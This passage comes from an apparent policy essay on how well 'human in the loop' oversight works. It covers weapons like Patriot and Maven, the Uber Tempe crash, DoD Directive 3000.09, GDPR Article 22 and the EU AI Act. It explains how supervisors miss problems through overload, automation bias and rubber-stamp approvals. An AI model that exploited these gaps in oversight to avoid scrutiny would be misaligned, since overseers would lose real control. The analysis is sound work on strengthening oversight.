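Twelve systems bring the load down to 90%, which sounds manageable. But the decisions don't arrive at even intervals, and when several come together, a supervisor with only a tenth of the time to spare is slow to catch up. If they arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for a queue gives:

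mean wait = 45 seconds × load ÷ (1 − load)

At 90% load, the mean wait before the supervisor starts to look is 405 seconds, or nearly 7 minutes. With eight systems, the load is 60% and the mean wait is just over a minute. Going from eight systems to twelve makes the wait six times as long. These figures depend on how much decision times vary. If every decision took exactly 45 seconds, the waits would halve.

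A backlog of possible vetoes can be harder to notice than a backlog of approvals, because it may not hold up any work. If each system goes ahead after two minutes unless somebody objects, an overloaded supervisor will appear to have consented to every decision they didn't reach. With 20 systems, at least a third of the decisions would go through unexamined, and a log that recorded only objections would look the same as if the supervisor had examined them all.

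In 2009, the U.S. Air Force was cautious about having one pilot control several aircraft. Each operator then controlled one aircraft. The Air Force planned to have one pilot and four sensor operators control up to four aircraft at once, but only in "benign operations", such as the hours of transit between a base and the mission area.

The queue also assumes that each system reports its own doubtful decisions, which is the hardest part. Two fatal accidents (three if each aircraft is counted separately) show what can happen when the report is wrong or missing.

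### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects with radar, classifies them and recommends which to fire at. In automatic mode it can fire by itself while its crew watches. The Army designed it to stop heavy attacks by aircraft and missiles, in which a crew might have only seconds for each target.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew checked for the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's transmitter had lost power. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence.

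The board found that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

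On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the radar had shown a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

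A Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force judged this suitable for a heavy missile attack but not for this war, in which Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

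These cases are good evidence that the Army relied on conditions that didn't hold. In the first, the Patriot's operators were in the loop by the usual definition, since they were paying attention and fired the missile themselves. But they had no independent way to find out that the display was wrong, and the Tornado's crew died. In the second, the operators could have vetoed the launch only if they had known that making the launchers ready would also fire them. Neither case shows that a loop phrase misled anyone, because the inquiries traced the errors to software, training and communications.

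### The Tempe test car, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

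The NTSB found from the car's data that its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling briefly on "bicycle". Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

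The software did not determine that the woman was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard or the operator take control, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet away. Even then, the design ruled out hard braking because it would only have made the collision less severe. The operator started to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

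The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show, against company rules, and she had looked towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

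It also found that Uber had removed much of what might have compensated for such a failure. Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, since the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the rest. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, after a tablet made it easier to record events. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them using phones in less than a year.

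The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. People watch automation less closely when it rarely fails. The NTSB considered this tendency well established, and Uber had not done enough to counter it.

Here the record comes closer to showing that the idea of a supervisor misled a designer. Uber's engineers built a one-second delay into the car's emergency response and relied on the operator to act during it, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but not by waiting for an alert. Still, the role itself misled the engineers, and they could have made the same mistake if they had called the operator a safety driver.

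Uber's changes after the crash suggest it had come to the same view. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software no longer delayed braking, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before impact.

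### Where supervision works

Supervision can still be a good idea. A supervisor who doesn't have to approve every harmless action has more time to examine unusual ones. For some tasks, having a person in the loop is also worse than not having one. Emergency braking, for example, could come too late if it had to wait for the driver's permission.

Supervision suits work in which problems develop more slowly than a person responds. If a pump takes six hours to overfill a tank, an operator has time to check the level, call a colleague and close a valve. A mean wait of 7 minutes would hardly matter there, but the whole event in Tempe lasted less than 7 seconds.

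On-the-loop supervision also suits tasks where mistakes can be undone. An agent that tidies a company's files can move them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, so a supervisor who spots an error the next morning can restore them. A sent email is harder to reverse because the recipient may have read it, but a ten-minute hold before sending gives the supervisor time to veto it with little disruption.

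Many jobs involve some decisions that must be made too fast for a person and others that can wait for one. Designers can divide them as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed for the Moon. The machine handles the fast decisions, using protections that don't depend on the supervisor's attention. The person decides where the machine may work, what it should do next and when it should stop for the day.

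## Loop language in the rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, reissued in January 2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It contains no general requirement for a human in the loop before a weapon uses lethal force, although US military officials have often described their policy that way.

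A commander can exercise that judgment well before the weapon finds a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that nobody has to control the weapon manually. Suppose a commander concludes that only enemy radars are transmitting in a certain valley and sends a drone to attack whatever transmits there. The commander has exercised judgment, but nobody approves the individual targets. Israel's Harpy drone already works this way. It can circle for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from the think tank CSIS.

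### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. This category includes homing missiles that steer themselves after launch. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input once activated is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", but this is its own interpretation. CSIS points out that "human in the loop" never appears in the directive.

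The 2012 version let the military use its ordinary approval process for three kinds of weapon:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. If one was on an unmanned vehicle and lost communications, it must not select new targets by itself.
- Autonomous weapons that defended occupied bases or crewed vehicles under human supervision, against attacks that left little time or came in large numbers. They must not select humans as targets.
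- Autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

Any other use needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive this review, except for the legal review it included.

The directive also sets engineering requirements. The weapon has to work against enemies who adapt to it. It has to finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily, see its status and switch its functions on and off. A rule requiring only that a human be in the loop would secure none of this. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado, for example, was in the loop but had a misleading display.

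The 2023 reissue kept this approach. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) also thought little had changed, and called the reissue an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* did clarify that an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that they fall outside what officials approved.

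### A documented misreading

In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS quoted him in 2022 and said he was "simply wrong".

The text of the directive supports CSIS. A drone is not a human target, so the 2012 exemption covered a supervised weapon defending an occupied base against a sudden or massed drone attack. The weapon could fire by itself while an operator watched, and nobody had to authorise each engagement. Pelini would have been more accurate if he had said that the exemption required supervision, because a weapon with no supervisor would have needed the senior review.

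CSIS also criticised General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, for saying in April 2021 that a lethal decision about a person must involve a human. Murray's remark is weaker evidence of a misreading, because he described this as his own line and said only that he thought it was well within current policy. The news outlet that reported the remark got the policy wrong by calling the requirement official.

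Pelini's statement shows that someone with influence over weapons requirements held a false belief about the rules and expressed it in terms of the loop. It doesn't show that the phrase caused the belief, which he could have picked up from a general wariness within the military about autonomous weapons. CSIS also doesn't identify a weapon that his office rejected or redesigned because of this belief.

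The mistake was common, however. A writer whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, and that advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement".

A mistaken belief in a ban might help explain why the senior review was used so little. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one (DefenseScoop, 2023). CSIS took the lack of applicants as evidence of how demanding the review was. Another possibility is that the military could get most of what it wanted from semi-autonomous weapons. Gubrud (2015) had warned that the directive approved these, even when they were intended to kill people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable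 of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Operators of those weapons are instructed to keep a human in the loop, but the hardware would work without one.

Horowitz hoped that the 2023 wording would give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". As with the AMRAAM missile, this is true only if the loop includes the decision to launch. By that definition, even a Harpy has a human in the loop, and probably every other weapon does too.

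### The directive at the end of 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no revised version seems to have become public by early December.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these requests through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill Congress passes every year. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the act for fiscal year 2026, it must also report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update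 if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These requirements come close to mandating a human on the loop, though the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

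The House version is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in mid-October that the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. A separate Senate bill from June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

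The difference between the directive and its popular description also mattered in a contract dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March unprecedented coercion. The safeguard on weapons ruled out something that the directive allowed after a senior review. If US policy had required a human in the loop, that safeguard would have restricted the Pentagon very little.

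The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command dedicated to them.

### Meaningful human control

The main rival to "appropriate human judgment" is "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 proposed it in 2013, in a paper asking the UK government to commit to such control over individual attacks. The group argued that hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals isn't really in control either. It included the word "meaningful" to rule out the second case, and deliberately left the word undefined so that states could negotiate what it should require.

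In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, tried to make "meaningful human control" more specific by listing what it requires, including predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, an opportunity for timely human action, and accountability. Several of these are properties of the equipment or the organisation, so a person who is merely present when the weapon fires cannot supply them.

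The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract definition in 2018, with two conditions called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a tank but would call off the attack if a school bus stopped beside it. A weapon that attacks despite the bus fails this condition, even if the commander approved the target. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

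On this definition, a weapon could be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop when it fires, provided that it responded to the right reasons and someone suitable was responsible. A weapon could also fail to meet the definition even with a human in the loop. This philosophical standard therefore differs from what many campaigners want, which is for a person to decide on each attack.

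The United States explained its preference for "judgment" in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It pointed out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, if they only pressed a button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommended. Article 36 gives a very similar example, which suggests that the two sides share some concerns. The United States also argued that more automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intentions better. For example, a guided missile that corrects its own course may be more likely to hit the intended building than an unguided bomb.

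The main disagreement is over who sets the minimum. Supporters of meaningful human control generally want a threshold in international law that would ban any weapon below it. The US paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and said that the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A state that applies this standard decides for itself how much judgment is enough. That suits a government that wants to keep its options open, but it also avoids holding a missile interceptor, which may have seconds to act, to the same test as a drone that hunts vehicles for hours.

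Other governments use a mix of terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that British defence documents refer to both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove also reports that 42 states, not including Australia, backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

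### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles did not define how much control that responsibility requires.

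UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Parties to the existing weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next, and the talks ended on the 21st. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, reports that more than 100 states had wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block the proposal.

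Governments agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well. Bot Mutiny called the outcome a collapse, while an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), said countries had opened a path to an agreement. Both descriptions are defensible, because after more than a decade of talks governments have agreed to start writing rules but not on whether the rules will be binding.

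### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised a different problem, because people did make the final decisions. The US military used Maven, which began in 2017 as software for identifying objects in drone footage. The current version, built by Palantir, combines images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff send the targets they approve to units that can strike them. It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

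That is one target every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all could not have given any of them much thought, but ten officers working in parallel around the clock would have had more than 14 minutes for each. Military planners also prepare many targets before a war starts. The number of strikes doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them, and the military has not published the figures that would.

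One of the early strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. NOTUS reported that the United States hit the school by mistake and that outdated data had reportedly labelled it as a military facility. Newsweek, drawing on press reports that cited US officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

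These accounts could all be true. If a database lists a school as a barracks, software can retrieve the entry correctly, and an officer can read it carefully and approve the strike in good faith. The approval is then only as reliable as the entry. Extra time would help only if the officer used it to check other evidence, such as a recent satellite image or a warning from another analyst.

A much older case, which didn't involve AI, shows that a mistaken strike can happen even with people in the loop at every stage. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have caught the error still had the embassy at its previous address. An intelligence officer had doubts about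 the target, but they didn't stop the strike.

A human's final decision can still be valuable at high speed, because it gives investigators someone to question and lets an officer reject a strike whose likely harm to civilians is excessive, if the screen shows that harm. But the officer can't independently check the facts without another source. The public record doesn't yet show what the officer who approved the Minab strike saw, so it isn't possible to tell from that case how much of the blame belongs to the software, the data or the people.

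### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop", a phrase that CSIS had found missing from the rules for other weapons. Earlier that year, Britain, France and the United States had jointly made a similar promise. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

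These pledges differ in scope. The US review covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, so it should extend to at least some of the warning and analysis the president receives beforehand. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. The Senate committee's 2027 draft is similarly narrow. Liang notes that it would prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but not for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered.

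The earlier stages matter because a leader might have only minutes to respond to a warning. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five US missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov could make a useful judgment because he had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the satellites. A pledge that covers only the final decision would still allow a government to combine its satellite and radar data in one AI system and give its leader a single answer.

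None of the pledges provides for inspection, so other countries have to take them on trust. But governments that already want to keep the decision for themselves can easily honour them. No president gains much from giving up that decision, whereas an air-defence commander may lose a ship by waiting for approval.

### Upstream choices and useful vagueness

Critics of loop language argue that it draws attention to the last approval and away from earlier choices, such as what counts as a target, which records the software uses and how certain it must be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would be a large change because the directive applies only to weapons. Software that recommends targets for people to approve may fall outside it, however much it influences the choice.

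The critics are right that the earlier choices can matter more than the approval, as the Patriot shootdowns show. It is less clear that loop language is responsible for the gap. The directive doesn't use the phrase. It applies to weapons that "select and engage targets", and it regulates some earlier stages, including testing, training and the design of the controls. If Maven falls outside these rules, it is because of this legal definition, not loop language.

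Defenders can reply that vague wording allowed governments to agree on something, and that a more exact text might have won no support. Countries that disagreed about a ban supported the 2019 principles, and by November 2024 the United States had persuaded 58 states to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI. China and the United States could affirm human control over nuclear weapons without comparing their command systems.

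This is a reasonable defence of vague wording in diplomacy, although even there it has limits, since the Geneva talks still stalled over whether the rules should be binding. It works less well for instructions to people who buy and build weapons. Diplomats usually know which questions they have left open, but Pelini, whose office had to decide what a counter-drone weapon could do, thought that question was already settled in the policy. The Senate draft would give someone in his position more guidance. Its requirement to record the data behind target selection would also help investigators trace a mistaken strike to an outdated entry, if Congress applied it to systems like Maven.

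## Human oversight in civilian AI law and standards

Civilian law required human involvement in some automated decisions before anyone described this as keeping a person "in the loop". A French law of January 1978 barred courts from using an automated profile as a basis for any decision that assessed a person's behaviour. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. The European Union adopted a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive. While drafting the directive, the European Commission explained that a computer's output can look so objective that the official using it gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility.

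The Commission was worried about people deferring to machines, but the rule it wrote restricted only decisions that no person took part in, as does the rule that replaced it.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, an online lender's software might refuse a loan application that no employee has read. The lender may do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

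Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee glances at the software's refusal and signs it, the lender can argue that a person made the decision and that the article doesn't apply. If that argument succeeds, the applicant loses the right to contest the decision under Article 22, and can be worse off than if no person had been involved.

Europe's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in their guidance. They said that an organisation cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the position on fabricated involvement, but wanted a clearer line between a person who decides using an automated profile and an algorithm that decides without meaningful human input.

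Several drivers challenged Uber in the Dutch courts after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber told the court that two employees had to agree on each deactivation. In 2021 a district court accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put a similar test into statute, defining a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. But the act also allows many more such decisions, keeping the stricter limits mainly for those that use sensitive data such as health records.

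### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders in Germany commonly check applicants with SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After one lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

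The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to close a gap in the rules on automated decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under those rules, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This had been in dispute since 2017, when the regulators first took this view and Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*,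 reported that the regulation didn't seem to say so.

The ruling moved the legal test from the final approval to the earlier step that largely determined it. Critics of loop language in weapons policy want a similar change. The court also didn't have to decide whether any bank employee was rubber-stamping decisions, which is hard to prove from outside.

The ruling leaves many cases unsettled, however. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that its conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A lender that refuses 60 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, and accepts the others because of their savings or job history, might fall outside the ruling. The court did not specify a refusal rate, and the rate alone could mislead, because if the score predicts defaults well, a careful loan officer who studied every file would also refuse most low-scoring applicants. An investigator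 would have to find out what the officer looked at and what could have changed the officer's mind.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

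### What providers and deployers must do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight requirements to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

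- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and the fact that this one does suggests that its drafters knew overseers could fail. But the duty is only to help people stay aware of the bias, so a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, even if overseers still accept wrong outputs as often as before.

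The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the provider includes a screen that shows why the software ranked someone low and a button that puts the applicant back on the shortlist. The employer must choose a recruiter who understands the screen and is allowed to press the button. If the recruiter has 400 applications to check in an afternoon, the button will make little difference. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, although an applicant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job.

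Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't mention loops, and it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Researchers supplied the loop terms. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci et al., 2025) reviewed 58 papers on the Act and sorted the relationship between people and automation into "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-the-loop". A supervisor who watches the system and can step in may be enough for Article 14, but the same arrangement could still break the GDPR if the software rejects job applicants by itself.

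### Two people for a face match

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human in the loop in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover checking that somebody is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks.

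How much a second check helps depends on why people make mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match about once in a hundred. But if half of each checker's mistakes come from faces so alike that anyone would confuse them, both will confirm just over five in a hundred. Verifying separately stops the checkers from influencing each other, but it doesn't help when the photographs would mislead both of them.

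A recital in the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the rule requires less independence than it may seem to. If the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, it also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### A delayed start and unfinished standards

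None of these AI Act duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

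The lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the law. The committees that write the standards therefore have a large say in what it means in practice to oversee a system "effectively".

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. In 2023 the Commission asked them to specify which oversight measures a provider should build in and which it should leave to the deployer, including ways for users to understand, monitor and influence the system. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline that covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

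International standards are further along on controllability, a narrower subject. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, treats controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. It covers whether the controller can observe and change the system's state, how control passes between them, how much time and other resources this takes, and what happens if something is uncertain during the handover. Engineers who studied pilots would recognise these concerns. For instance, if a nurse needs 20 seconds to take over from software that controls a drug pump, the pump has to remain safe until then.

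A system can meet this definition without any human overseeing it, because the controller may be another machine. It can also meet it with a human controller who never notices a problem. The related vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or intended area of use without outside intervention or oversight. A drone that picks its own targets within a mission wouldn't qualify, although it is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

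There is still no settled way for an inspector to check whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a training course. To learn whether staff would use the button, the inspector could plant wrong recommendations among real ones. But if staff caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties in per cent, and halving that range would take about 200 planted errors. Small companies in particular will probably prefer the checklist.

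### A score for humans in the loop

Checklists can also rank countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring national AI policies from 1 to 5 on many criteria, including "Human-in-the-Loop Requirements". A country scores 1 if it has no requirements for human oversight, 2 if it only encourages oversight, and 3, 4 or 5 if it requires a human in the loop for some, most or all critical decisions in high-risk uses.

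This scoring treats more humans in the loop as better, regardless of what they do. A country that made an official countersign every critical decision in high-risk uses would score 5, even if each signature took four seconds, while one that required a well-trained supervisor and a quick appeal might score lower on this point. For some systems, such as emergency braking in a car, the design needed for full marks would make people less safe.

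Prabhakar and colleagues state that they evaluate what a policy provides on paper and don't estimate its results. Requirements in a statute are much easier to find than their effects. They also score meaningful human control, the oversight of autonomous systems, and override and deactivation as separate points. Under their default weights, the loop score is only 1% of the total, so raising it from 1 to 5 adds 0.04 points to a country's overall score.

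A phrase can lose its conditions when somebody turns it into a measure, as happened with this scale. There is no sign yet that the scale has misled a government. The risk would grow if ministers began writing laws with the ranking in mind, because requiring a signature is an easy way to gain points.

### The case against requiring a human

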